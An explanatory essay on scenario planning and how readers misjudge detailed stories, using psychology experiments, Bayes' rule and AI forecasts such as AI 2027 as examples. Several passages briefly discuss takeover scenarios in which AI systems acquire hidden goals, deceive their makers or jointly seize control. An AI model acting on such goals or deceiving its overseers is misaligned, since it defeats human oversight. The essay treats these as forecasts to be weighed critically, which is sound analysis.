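According to the account that made scenario planning famous, Shell's managers recognised a crisis they had already studied and cut back their expansion plans sooner than their competitors did. Shell's success attracted other companies to the method. By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies, reported using it, according to *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014).

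It is much less clear how far the scenarios caused Shell's success. The best-known account is Wack's own, in two articles from 1985. Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde note in *Borrowing from Keynes’ A Treatise on Probability* that people still widely cite these articles as evidence that the method works. Wack wanted scenarios to make managers question their picture of reality. But Crawford recounts in *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology* that Wack said, on retiring from Shell, that managers' mental maps were among the hardest things to change. This makes it harder to assume that a presentation in 1972 explains what managers did in 1974.

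Even a perfect record of Shell's meetings could not show what the company would have done without the scenarios. Shell may have done well because it had more adaptable managers than its rivals, or refineries that were easier to convert. Its case is also famous because things went well. If 380 of the Fortune 1000 companies used scenarios and each had a 5% chance of a striking success for unrelated reasons, about 19 would have had a success story even if the method did nothing. To judge the method, a researcher would also need to know about companies that wrote scenarios and then went bankrupt, and companies that did well without them.

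### What the experiments measured

Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, observe that most of the literature explains how to do scenario planning and asserts that it works, but rarely offers robust evidence. Phadnis and colleagues found only three earlier experiments on whether scenarios affect managers' judgement, all with students.

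Two of these experiments tested whether scenarios reduce overconfidence, and their results seemed to conflict. In 1993, Paul Schoemaker had MBA students forecast figures such as a company's profit margin or market share, with a range around each forecast. The students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and uncertainty in judgmental forecasting*, gave 186 participants one scenario, two scenarios or none, and asked them to forecast a quantity over the next fifty years. Participants who read scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none, and reading two conflicting scenarios did not make them less confident than reading one.

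The contradiction may be smaller than it looks, because a person can give a wider range and also feel surer that it contains the truth. Kuhn and Sniezek measured these two things separately. Their experiment also had a control group, which Schoemaker's did not, and Schoemaker's students knew more about their subject.

Phadnis and colleagues studied experts who were advising on real decisions. They ran three workshops for American transport agencies, which had to decide whether to invest in roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. The participants included company executives and government planners. Each completed a questionnaire, then studied one randomly assigned scenario in a group and judged the investments under that scenario. They then answered the same questions again, heard about all the scenarios, and answered a third time.

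In the first workshop, experts changed 189 of 343 judgements (55%) between the first and last questionnaires, either in their recommendation or in their confidence. In the second, they changed 198 of 285 (69%). The changes went in both directions, and average confidence in the second workshop rose only from 81.1% to 81.4%. Using several scenarios did not make these experts systematically more or less confident.

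A single scenario did push opinions in a particular direction. The second workshop's experts changed 62 judgements about investments that their group had called useful in its scenario, and 63% of those changes were favourable, compared with 47% of all changes. For investments the group had called wasteful, 69% of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53% overall. Part of this may come from wanting to be consistent, because the experts had just voted on which investments were useful. But they had received their scenarios at random, so receiving one was no reason to think it more likely. A minister who reads only *AI 2027* may likewise come to favour policies that suit that scenario, regardless of how likely it is.

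The scenarios had the least effect on people who were already certain. In both workshops, experts changed only about 36% of the judgements they were most confident about at the start. If AI experts behave the same way, scenarios would be least likely to change the minds of those most certain about when AGI will arrive.

The clearest sign of a benefit came from the third workshop, where 27 experts chose between committing money to specific projects and three more flexible ways of investing. The share of their recommendations for specific projects fell from 65% before the workshop to 50% afterwards, while the share for the two most flexible options rose from 20% to 34%. Advocates of scenarios would hope for this shift, since flexible plans are easier to change when the future surprises people.

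However, none of the workshops had a control group, so a day of discussion with colleagues might have had the same effect without any scenarios. The study also does not show that the flexible choices were better. Keeping options open costs money, and a region that badly needs a bridge may suffer if its planners wait. Phadnis and colleagues did not try to measure outcomes, because too many other factors influence how an investment turns out.

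Experts disagree about how much such results prove. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues, 2023) argued for more experiments, and Schoemaker objected to how it described earlier ones. Derbyshire and colleagues replied that a single experiment rarely settles a theory but can add to the weight of evidence. That standard is fair, but there is very little experimental evidence so far.

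Evidence on actual performance is weaker still. A 2001 study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis found that firms using scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that successful firms may be more likely to take up scenario planning. The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 pieces of research and found that even good scenarios can have no effect in government when they contain irrelevant information, lack support from the people involved or have no firm place in the organisation. Fazer, a Finnish food company discussed in Ramirez and colleagues' article, similarly concluded that managers put scenarios aside too easily unless the company makes them part of its regular strategy reviews.

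### Informing the public or persuading it

*AI 2027* reached far more people than a technical report on the same subject would have. A reader who has never heard of automated AI research can follow how OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional AI company, uses it and why China wants to steal the company's technology. The AI Futures Project considers scenarios more engaging and easier to understand than abstract arguments, although they take longer to read.

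*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that a story can make a chain of events seem probable, or even inevitable, merely because each event follows naturally from the last. An equally coherent story could have the opposite ending, so a story's existence is not evidence for what happens in it. *AI 2027* has forecasting models behind it, but the post's author doubts that most readers have looked at them closely, and considers them faulty anyway. He compares them to the spreadsheets in his city's debates about railway projects, where supporters and opponents each choose the assumptions that give them the result they want.

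A commenter on the post replied that METR's measurements, the steady gains from larger models and benchmark results are all evidence that AGI is close, even if they don't prove it. He also argued that governments have to decide something, and that keeping current policy is a decision too. The author answered that keeping the status quo is often the best decision, and that the money could go to other causes with better evidence. In the post, he had accepted cheap, general preparation for emergencies but asked for stronger evidence before drastic measures aimed specifically at AI.

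The AI Futures Project concedes part of the objection. It warns that writers can become overconfident in a story after working out its details, and says that fixating on one scenario may be the method's biggest risk. Its remedies are outside reviewers, notes on which parts are uncertain, and several scenarios with different starting conditions. These should help careful readers, but many people will only see a summary or a video. Unum's strategy team made three-minute AI-generated videos of its scenarios, and Ramirez and colleagues praise the videos for engaging the executives and leaving less room for misunderstanding. But an equally engaging video could also make an unlikely future feel likely.

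The defenders are right that governments sometimes have to act on incomplete evidence, but this doesn't show that a story helps the public weigh that evidence. Kuhn and Sniezek's participants became more confident whichever scenario they read, and the transport experts shifted towards whatever suited the scenario they happened to receive. These results support the critics, although neither study involved AI or a story as elaborate as *AI 2027*.

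Researchers could run a more direct test fairly simply by randomly assigning people to read *AI 2027*, "Plateau" or a plain list of the trends behind both, then asking them how likely various outcomes are and which claims in the text are measurements and which are inventions. If the story readers changed their estimates more than the list readers but were worse at telling measurements from inventions, the critics would have a strong case. If the story readers were better at telling them apart, the stories' vividness would be worth having.

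## Why detail makes a story convincing and less probable

Every detail a writer adds to a scenario lowers the chance that it will come true. A story about an AI-driven recession that starts in Japan is less likely to come true than one that doesn't specify where the recession starts, because the less specific story also comes true if the recession starts in another country. Yet readers often find the more detailed version easier to believe.

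### Multiplying the steps

The conjunction rule states that two things cannot be more probable together than either is alone. A scenario therefore can't be more probable than its least probable step. Its exact probability is the product of the probabilities of all its steps, each judged on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened:

P(story) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × …

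Suppose a story has twelve steps, and each has an 80% chance once the steps before it have happened. A reader might accept every step, since each is likely. But the whole story has only about a 7% chance (0.8¹²). If each step had a 95% chance, the story would have about a 54% chance, and at 60% per step, about 0.2%.

Events in a story often make each other likelier, so the probability of each step depends on what has already happened. Sabotage of a data centre may be improbable in general but much more probable after one country has taken a large lead in AI. Multiplying the general probabilities will therefore give too low a figure for the whole story. Some steps also barely lower the story's probability. For example, a company that has automated all its programming will almost certainly hire fewer programmers.

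A sceptic can misuse the rule to make a future seem too improbable by dividing it into many steps. In 1961, someone could have listed twenty engineering problems blocking a moon landing by 1970, given each an 80% chance of being solved, and multiplied these to get a 1% chance of landing. But engineers who fail with one design try another, and a team that has solved ten hard problems is more likely to solve the eleventh. The multiplication gives the probability of one route, and an outcome with many routes can be far more probable than any of them.

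### Forecasters who preferred the longer story

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published experiments on whether people follow the conjunction rule. They had put some of their questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts in industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work.

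One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The average for the longer story was more than three times as high, although that story could not happen without the suspension.

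Two other pairs of questions gave similar results:

| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Diplomatic break: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and diplomatic break: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | 30% fall in American oil consumption: 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices and the same fall: 0.36% |
| 245 students | Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | Californian earthquake that causes such a flood: 3.1% |

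Each forecaster saw only one version of a question, so none contradicted themselves, and the error appears only when the groups are compared. Most people likewise read a scenario such as *AI 2027* without also seeing a version with half the events removed.

Tversky and Kahneman argued that people find it natural to ask how likely an effect would be if its cause happened. A diplomatic break would be fairly likely after an invasion of Poland. That higher probability then raises the forecaster's estimate that both events will happen, even if the forecaster understands the question.

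Motives have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman asked 171 students to rank the possible conclusions of a police investigation into a businessman by probability. One possibility given to half the students was that he had killed an employee, while the other half read that he had killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police. Students ranked the killing as more probable when it came with the motive, although he could have had other reasons. When the consultant in the accountancy example gives the competitor a commercial reason to release its AI agent for free, her story becomes easier to believe and better for tracing consequences, but less probable, because it excludes every other reason for the release.

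The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (1991) objects that most of the supposed errors in this line of research do not violate probability theory. He argues in part that, on one respected view, probabilities describe how often something happens in a long series of cases, so the rule would not apply to a single event such as a diplomatic break in 1983.

Some of Tversky and Kahneman's own results suggest that the form of the question makes a large difference. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. In a group of 147, 65% gave a higher figure for the second, which is impossible. When they asked for the number of men out of 100 instead of a percentage, only 25% made the mistake. The share fell to 11% among students who answered this version and first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

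Gigerenzer's objection is less persuasive when someone has to act on the estimate. An insurer that charged more to cover floods caused by earthquakes than to cover all floods would be making a mistake, whatever its view of probability. But the results with counts suggest a remedy. A reader of the recession story could imagine 1,000 possible futures, estimate how many contain an AI-driven recession, and then estimate how many of those recessions start in Japan.

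### Describing an outcome in parts

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more general explanation, that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Two descriptions of the same event can therefore get different probabilities. For example, people think a death is more likely to be from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than from "natural causes", although both phrases cover the same deaths. Listing the parts of an outcome raises its judged probability, and listing the parts of the alternative lowers it.

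This differs from the Istanbul result because listing the causes of natural death leaves the event unchanged, whereas adding an invasion to a diplomatic break makes the event narrower. A scenario writer can add either kind of detail. "AI causes a catastrophe by 2035" describes the same event as "AI causes a catastrophe by 2035 through a cyberattack, an engineered virus, a war or in some other way", but readers will probably give the second description a higher probability. The higher figure may be the more accurate one, because a reader who had forgotten about cyberattacks may have given the first description too low a probability.

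People's estimates are most clearly wrong when they cover every possibility and add up to more than 100%. In one of Tversky and Koehler's tests, each participant took the last digit of their phone number and estimated the percentage of couples with that many children. The average estimates for each digit added up to more than 100%. The digit came from participants' own phone numbers, so they could not have taken it as a hint from the researchers about the likely answer.

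*Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) describes how someone who judges one possibility at a time compares it with all the others lumped together. According to support theory, lumping them together makes the evidence for them seem weaker. A reader who judges five scenarios this way would therefore underestimate the evidence for the alternatives each time.

Practical experience does not remove the effect. Thirty-two men with experience planning searches for missing people judged a fictional case. Those who first considered five ways the missing person could have left the search area raised their estimate of the chance that he was outside it, compared with those who had considered possibilities inside it.

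In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the political psychologist Philip Tetlock describes finding the same problem in scenario exercises with political experts. In the early 1990s he asked specialists about the future of Japan and of Canada, including whether Quebec would secede. After working through detailed scenarios for a complete set of mutually exclusive futures, they gave those futures probabilities that added up to well over 100%.

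The exercise affected "foxes", Tetlock's term for experts who draw on many ideas and accept exceptions, more than "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big theory. Hedgehogs could dismiss a story that conflicted with their theory, but foxes could see how each story might come true and raised their probability estimates for too many of them. Foxes were generally the better forecasters in Tetlock's research, so a scenario workshop may most distort the judgement of the people a government would most want to consult.

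An organiser can make participants reduce their probabilities until they total 100%, which exposes the inflation. But if some futures had longer or better stories than others, their relative probabilities remain distorted. A scenario set with three vivid accounts of an arms race and half a page on stagnation could make an arms race seem more probable even after the correction.

### One story or a family of stories

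A scenario writer can reply that nobody expects every detail to come true, and that one detailed story represents many similar futures. *Why did you pick this setup?* makes this case on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In that book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, and they tell a story in which an AI called Sable does so.

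Yudkowsky and Soares accept that every detail is another chance for the story to be wrong. They chose an early starting date mainly because a story set close to the present is easier to write. They say the story could also begin with a breakthrough in long-term memory, or progress might stall for a decade until somebody finds a better algorithm. AI might also improve gradually, with people patching each problem, until AI systems acting together could take control. They think nearly all these paths lead to the same ending, so the ending is much easier to predict than the path.

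This reply is mathematically sound. If 100 stories exclude each other and each has a 0.5% chance, the chance that one of them comes true is 50%. So the possibility that Chinese spies never steal the model's weights is a good reason to dismiss the race ending of *AI 2027* only if that ending depends on the theft. A reader can test this by removing the theft and asking whether the company would still have a reason to automate its research and trust a system it can't check.

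But a writer can turn one story into a hundred by changing the month or the names, so the number of stories doesn't measure their combined probability. All the stories may also share an assumption. Suppose every story of disaster requires AI systems to acquire goals that their developers did not intend and cannot detect, and a reader gives this a 30% chance. By the conjunction rule, the chance that any of the stories comes true is then at most 30%, even if there are a thousand of them. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their case rests on the book's general arguments and not on the details of the story. If a reader rejects those arguments, the existence of many variants of the story gives her no reason to change her mind.

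Many unlikely stories of failure can also add up to a substantial risk for an optimistic scenario. Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios favour an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a plan failing. In *AI 2040*, an agreement between the United States and China has to hold for years. Suppose it could break down in 20 independent ways, each with a 3% chance. A story about any one of them would seem far-fetched, but the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%.

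### The likeliest path and the median date

Choosing the most likely event at each step produces a story that is more likely than any other single story of the same length and detail, at least if earlier choices don't greatly change the odds of later ones. But the story's date can still be too early. In a made-up example, AI has to pass through three stages, starting in 2025. Each stage has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking three, regardless of how long the others take.

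| Number of slow stages | Number of paths | Probability of each path | Combined probability | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 21.6% | 21.6% | 2028 |
| 1 | 3 | 14.4% | 43.2% | 2030 |
| 2 | 3 | 9.6% | 28.8% | 2032 |
| 3 | 1 | 6.4% | 6.4% | 2034 |

The most likely path has no slow stages and leads to arrival in 2028. But 2030 is twice as likely as 2028, because three different paths lead to it. It is also the median, since the chance of arrival is only 21.6% by 2028 and 64.8% by 2030. A writer who picked the most likely length for every stage would set her story in 2028, even though there is a 78% chance that the real date is later.

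*AI 2027* has this gap between story and forecast. Its writers considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later, so they thought AGI would more likely than not arrive after 2027. After *AI 2027* appeared, forecasts of AGI on the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold had a similar shape, with a peak around the end of 2027 and a median in 2031.

The right date to use depends on the decision. A government that needs three years to build an emergency response to dangerous AI can't wait for the median date, because there is an even chance that the AI will arrive before then. It should plan for a date early enough to make the risk of being late acceptable. A university deciding how many programmers to train over the next decade needs the whole range of dates, and would be wrong to treat 2027 as the forecast.

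### Whether "plausible" means anything different

Many scenario planners avoid these problems by calling their stories plausible and making no claim about probability. This works only if readers distinguish plausibility from probability. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do.

The participants were 264 people with university degrees, recruited through an online platform. After a short training session, they studied diagrams of the causes that could raise or lower COVID-19 deaths in England or house prices in the United Kingdom. They saw the current figure, then gave a high and a low value for a date some months ahead. Depending on their group, they were asked for "probable", "plausible" or "surprising" values. Half the diagrams for each subject were simple and half were complex.

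For house prices, the average gap between the high and low values was:

| Word in the instructions | With a simple diagram | With a complex diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | £66,000 | £85,000 |
| Plausible | £100,000 | £83,000 |
| Surprising | £174,000 | £213,000 |

The word "surprising" produced wider ranges than "plausible" or "probable" for both house prices and deaths. "Plausible" produced a slightly wider range than "probable" for house prices, but the difference for deaths was not statistically significant. The complexity of the diagram made no clear difference to the range, although the researchers had expected people to see more uncertainty when there were more causes.

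At the end, participants rated how well statements described the word in their instructions. Those in the "plausible" group tended to link three statements: that an outcome makes causal sense, that it follows from a compelling story, and that nothing stands in its way. If people generally think this way, adding details that make a story more compelling will make it seem more plausible, even when they make it less probable.

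The experiment has clear limits. The participants were not experts in either subject and worked alone for about 20 minutes, while real scenario teams often spend days discussing a topic they know well. The experiment also tested only the stage of the method in which people choose extreme values. But changing one word in a workshop takes almost no effort, so a team writing AI scenarios could ask its members which results in 2028 would surprise them, as well as which they find plausible.

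### The dispute over probabilities

The Centre for Future Generations decided against giving likelihoods to its scenarios. It wanted policymakers to understand each possible future and the decisions that could lead there, and to discuss what they could do about it, rather than focus on which path was more probable. This concern is reasonable because an official who reads that a scenario has a 5% chance may stop reading, even though a 5% chance of disaster would justify a great deal of preparation. The chance may also depend on what she and her colleagues decide after reading the scenario.

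Ramirez and colleagues, who advocate the Oxford approach to scenario planning, write that a good scenario is "plausible, not probable", and that people cannot judge what is probable when uncertainty is deep. This is a good argument against false precision. But an executive who spends £10 million preparing for one scenario and nothing on another has made a rough judgement about probability and cost, even if she has never written it down.

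The climate scientist Stephen Schneider made the best-known case for giving scenarios probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say how likely any of them was. Schneider wrote in *Nature* the following year that policymakers needed to know the odds of dangerous warming. If experts didn't estimate those odds, he argued, users would make their own guesses, often with less knowledge, and many would treat the scenarios as equally likely.

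Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that future emissions depend on human choices, so researchers could not give them probabilities as they could for a physical quantity they had measured many times. Their reply shows that such probabilities would be subjective, but it doesn't address Schneider's concern about what users do without them.

A reader who gave the Centre's five scenarios equal weight would put the chance of "Plateau" at 20%. If the Centre had split "Plateau" into two scenarios, the same reader would put the two at 33% combined, even though nothing about the world had changed. When scenarios are chosen for variety, their number is not evidence of how likely each one is. Derbyshire and colleagues' results also suggest that readers may take even the word "plausible" as a sign of what the authors expect.

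Because of the conjunction rule, the probability that a detailed story will happen exactly as written is close to zero, so stating it would tell readers very little. It is much more useful to give the probability of a broad type of future, defined well enough for people to recognise it later. An author could publish several stories without numbers and give probabilities for the types of future they represent, as long as the types don't overlap and together cover every possibility.

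The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel uses three broad scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but has no transformative effects. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The moderate scenario lies between them. In results published in 2025, the experts on average gave a 28% probability to slow progress and 23% to rapid progress, which leaves about half for moderate progress. The average expert therefore regarded neither extreme as negligible, which a minister couldn't learn from the number of scenarios alone.

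The descriptions still combine several achievements. If AI wrote all the world's software in 2030 but helped little with medical research, the experts might disagree about whether progress had been moderate or rapid. Someone who thinks every part of the rapid description must come true should give it a lower probability than someone who reads it as the best match for a very fast-moving world.

Another approach has one group write the stories and a different group estimate the odds. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for AI catastrophes that have never happened and that analysts may not have imagined. An agency, such as an insurer, a charity or a government body, would write a detailed account of a catastrophe. Insurance underwriters would estimate how likely it was over a given period and how much damage it would cause. The agency would use these figures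 to update its overall estimate of the risk, publish the result, and write another story.

The proposal builds on an American programme for terrorism insurance. In a 2024 questionnaire, the programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive material across Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the weight of the explosive and the wind direction. But it asked mainly for losses, not for the probability of the attack, so it is a precedent only for estimating losses, which is arguably the easier half of the proposal.

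The two estimates also need different amounts of detail. In one of Carpenter and colleagues' examples, a terrorist makes a nerve agent with help from AI and spreads it on the New York subway one February morning, in twenty carriages that 5,000 people use. An underwriter needs details like these to estimate medical costs, but they make the exact event so improbable that its probability is useless for setting a premium. The agency could instead ask for the losses in the specific story and the probability of a wider class, such as any AI-assisted chemical attack on a city's transport system. It would also have to choose classes that don't overlap, because, as Carpenter and colleagues recognise, it couldn't otherwise add up their probabilities.

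They recommend keeping the storytellers and the underwriters independent, so that no writer judges the odds of her own plot. But the underwriters still have to read the plot, and its detail can mislead them, just as the invasion of Poland misled forecasters in Istanbul who hadn't written that scenario. The agency could check for this by giving half the underwriters the full story and the other half only the wider class of event. If the average probability was higher for the full story, the agency would know that the detail had misled them.

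## Why an event that matches a story is weak evidence for it

An event that matches a scenario supports it only to the extent that the event was more likely if the scenario is right than if it is wrong. Readers often overlook this and take a match as a sign that the rest of the story will follow. Suppose a scenario in which AI does most office work by 2030 also has companies spending record sums on data centres in 2026. Companies would spend just as much in a future where AI disappoints and investors lose their money in 2028, so the spending wouldn't help a reader tell which of the two futures is coming.

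### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule turns this comparison into a calculation:

odds after the event = odds before the event × likelihood ratio

A scenario's odds are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, so a 10% probability means odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the event if the scenario is right divided by its probability if the scenario is wrong. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. No detailed story comes true word for word, so "right" has to mean that the future follows the story's main course, even if details such as the size of a protest differ.

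Suppose a reader gives a scenario a 10% chance. Then something happens that had a 90% chance if the scenario is right and a 70% chance if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.29, which raises the odds from 1/9 to 1/7 and the probability to 12.5%. The author can truthfully claim to have predicted the event with 90% confidence, even though it should make the reader only slightly more confident in the scenario.

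Now suppose the event had a 50% chance if the scenario is right and a 5% chance if it is wrong. The ratio of these chances is 10, so the odds rise to 10/9 and the probability to about 53%. The author was less sure of this event, but it is much better evidence because it would rarely happen if the scenario were wrong.

A reader can also work out the most that an event could do for any scenario, without knowing what the scenario contains. Günther and Friedrich, in *A Bayesian Justification for the Scenario Approach to Legal Proof*, use Bayes' rule to compare rival accounts of a crime. For a scenario S and evidence E, they write it as:

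P(S given E) = P(S) × P(E given S) / P(E)

P(E given S) can't be more than 1, so an event can't raise the scenario's probability by a factor of more than 1 / P(E). If the reader thought the event was 50% likely, it can at most double the scenario's probability. An event she thought was 80% likely can raise it by at most a quarter, for example from 10% to 12.5%.

A scenario that fits the evidence well can still be unlikely if it was very improbable to begin with. Günther and Friedrich imagine a story in which aliens kill the victim and arrange all the evidence exactly as the police find it. Nobody should believe this story, even though it fits everything the police know.

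### Rivals with the same opening

When two of its scenarios began the same way, the Centre for Future Generations used "the same starter content" until a distinctive event separated them. The two endings of "Plateau", for example, are identical until FrontierAI's huge training run finishes in mid-2027. Any event before then that matches the story supports both endings equally, with a likelihood ratio of 1 between them.

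The Centre's scenarios also overlap with one another. In the set that Özcan and colleagues published, software teams routinely use coding agents by mid-2026 in "Plateau", the slow scenario. In "Diplomacy", a faster one, many programmers accept most of an AI's suggestions by the end of 2026. In "Take-off", agents can build whole applications from February 2026. If programmers hand most of their work to AI in 2026, that will fit all three scenarios.

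Scenarios by different teams can also contain the same event. In the Centre's "Arms Race", Chinese spies decide to wait for a better American model before stealing one, much as in *AI 2027*, and they take several in 2027. A real theft would match both stories, but "Arms Race" leads to a war or a nuclear standoff over Taiwan, while *AI 2027* leads to a decision about an AI system that may be working against its makers.

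Suppose a reader gives each of two such scenarios a 10% chance and the remaining 80% to everything else. Both scenarios open with the same event, which has a 90% chance under either scenario and a 45% chance otherwise. She therefore gives the event a probability of 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.36, or 54%. When it happens, the probability of each scenario rises to 0.09 / 0.54, or about 17%. Both authors can claim a success, but because the two probabilities rise equally, the reader is no closer to knowing which scenario is right.

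### From the opening to the ending

Evidence for a story's opening may not be evidence that the ending will follow. Suppose the opening has a 30% chance, and the ending has a 20% chance if the opening happens. The whole story then has a 6% chance. If early events match the story and raise the probability of the opening to 80%, the probability of the whole story rises to 16%. Even if the entire opening came true, it would reach only 20%, because nothing so far has tested whether the opening leads to the ending.

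Philosophers call this the tacking problem. An accurate prediction of an eclipse supports the theory of gravity, so it also raises the probability of the combined claim that the theory of gravity is true and Portugal will win the next World Cup. But it has no bearing on whether Portugal will win. Similarly, accurate details about the AI agents of 2025 raise the probability of the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, but they don't show whether advanced systems will acquire goals that their makers can't detect.

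Some authors, such as Yudkowsky and Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that their story's ending doesn't depend on how AI develops. This is a reasonable defence when some details turn out wrong. But if the ending has a 20% chance whichever way AI develops, it still has a 20% chance after the opening comes true, so an author who uses this defence can't also count early matches as support for the ending.

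A scenario's early events do support its later ones when both depend on the same uncertain assumption. For example, a scenario might assume that AI will keep improving rapidly without new scientific ideas, and use this to explain its events in both 2026 and 2028. Rapid improvement in 2026 would make the later events more likely. This applies only partly to *AI 2027*, because the trends behind its 2026 events could continue without AI speeding up its own development enough for the leap in 2027.

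### Counting the hits

A long story will contain some correct claims by luck. Suppose a scenario makes 50 loose claims about the next two years, such as "a large company announces AI-related layoffs", and claims like these come true 40% of the time whoever makes them. An author with no special insight would get about 20 right. If the claims were independent, anything from 14 to 26 would be unsurprising. A list of 20 correct predictions would look impressive to a reader who didn't know the scenario made 50.

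Suppose an author with insight would get 60% of a scenario's claims right, and an author relying on luck would get 40%. If 30 of 50 claims came true, that would favour insight over luck by about 58 to 1. Twenty-five hits would favour neither, and 20 would favour luck by about 58 to 1. So an author could get half of the predictions right without giving readers any reason to trust the rest. Anyone grading a scenario needs to estimate how many predictions a less insightful author would have got right.

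This calculation treats every claim as a separate test, but the events in a scenario often share a cause. Ten independent events with likelihood ratios of 1.3 have a combined ratio of 1.3¹⁰, or about 14, which would raise a scenario's probability from 10% to about 60%. But if the ten events are record chip sales, rising electricity demand, a shortage of electricians, higher share prices and six other effects of one investment boom, they are not independent. A reader who has already counted the boom as evidence should expect these effects whether or not the scenario is right. The ten events may then have a combined ratio only slightly above 1.3, which would raise the scenario's probability from 10% to about 13%.

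To avoid double counting, she can take the events in order and ask how much more likely the scenario makes each one, given the events before it. She should treat misses the same way. If a financial crash in 2027 stopped the construction of data centres, delayed new models and reduced hiring, a critic could list a dozen failed predictions, but most would come from the author's single failure to foresee the crash.

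### Loose wording and hindsight

A vague claim can match many events. "AI agents cause serious disruption" could describe a strike, a data leak, a fall in share prices or a week of cancelled trains. The more events that would count as a match, the more likely a match is, even if the scenario is wrong. An event that matched "An AI agent halts trading on a major stock exchange for a full day by the end of 2027" would be much better evidence.

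The person choosing the matches can also make a scenario look better than it is. If a supporter posts 15 passages that came true, readers can't tell whether the scenario made 20 claims or 200, or how many events the supporter compared with each passage before finding one that fitted.

After an event, even someone who tries to be fair will find it hard to judge how likely it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimate how likely each of four possible outcomes had been. He told some groups that one of the outcomes had happened, naming a different one to each group. People tended to give a higher probability to the outcome they had been told. In a further experiment he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still overestimated how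 well they would have predicted it.

Hindsight can distort either half of the likelihood ratio. A supporter may remember the scenario as predicting the event more clearly than it did. A sceptic may feel that anybody could have seen the event coming, and so overestimate how likely it was without the scenario. They can avoid much of the argument if they both write down the two probabilities before the event. If they didn't, they could look for forecasts published at the time.

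### When readers act on the story

A famous scenario can help bring about the events it describes. If a minister reads *AI 2027* and sets up a national AI project because she fears losing a race with China, the scenario will seem to have predicted the project. But the project may only show that the scenario persuaded her. Any estimate of how likely the event would be if the scenario were wrong has to include the chance that people act on the scenario anyway.

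A scenario can also make its own prediction fail by influencing the people who read it. A company that reads about Chinese spies stealing a model may improve its security and prevent a theft that would otherwise have happened. The prediction will then be false, even though the scenario was right about the danger.

AI systems may also learn from such stories. Developers train language models on text that can include fiction and forecasts about machines that deceive their makers. If a model under test starts to sound like one of these machines, it may partly be imitating its training text. The resemblance would then be weaker evidence that the story's author understood how AI systems acquire goals. A model that imitates a story could still do damage.

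### Prediction and accommodation

Courts also have to decide how strongly the facts support a story that fits them. *A Scenario Approach to the Simonshaven Case* (van Koppen and Mackor, 2020) discusses a woman who died of severe injuries in a Dutch wood in August 2009. The prosecution claimed that her husband had beaten her to death. He told the police as soon as they arrived that a man had jumped out of the bushes and attacked the couple.

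The trial court treated the blood on the husband's shoes as evidence of his guilt. Van Koppen and Mackor disagree, because he was close to his wife during the attack in both accounts and would probably have had her blood on him either way. If he had instead said that a falling branch killed her, the same blood might have counted against him. The value of the evidence therefore depends on which accounts the court compares.

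They distinguish three ways in which a fact can be related to a scenario:

- **Creation.** The investigators build the scenario from the fact. The prosecution started from the violent death and the husband's presence, so neither could serve as a new test of its story.
- **Accommodation.** The investigators find a fact they did not expect and adjust the scenario to fit. An unknown man's DNA turned up on a cartridge, and the prosecution supposed that it had got there before the crime.
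- **Prediction.** The scenario implies something that nobody yet knows, and investigators later find it. The husband's story implied that a violent stranger was at large in the area.

The following year, a man killed two women in the same area in the way the husband had described. He confessed, and police found a map in his house marking places where he had dug pits to hide in. There was a similar pit near the spot where the husband's wife had died. The prosecutor had said that the husband might as well have blamed Martians. Because the husband's story had seemed so unlikely, these discoveries were strong evidence for it.

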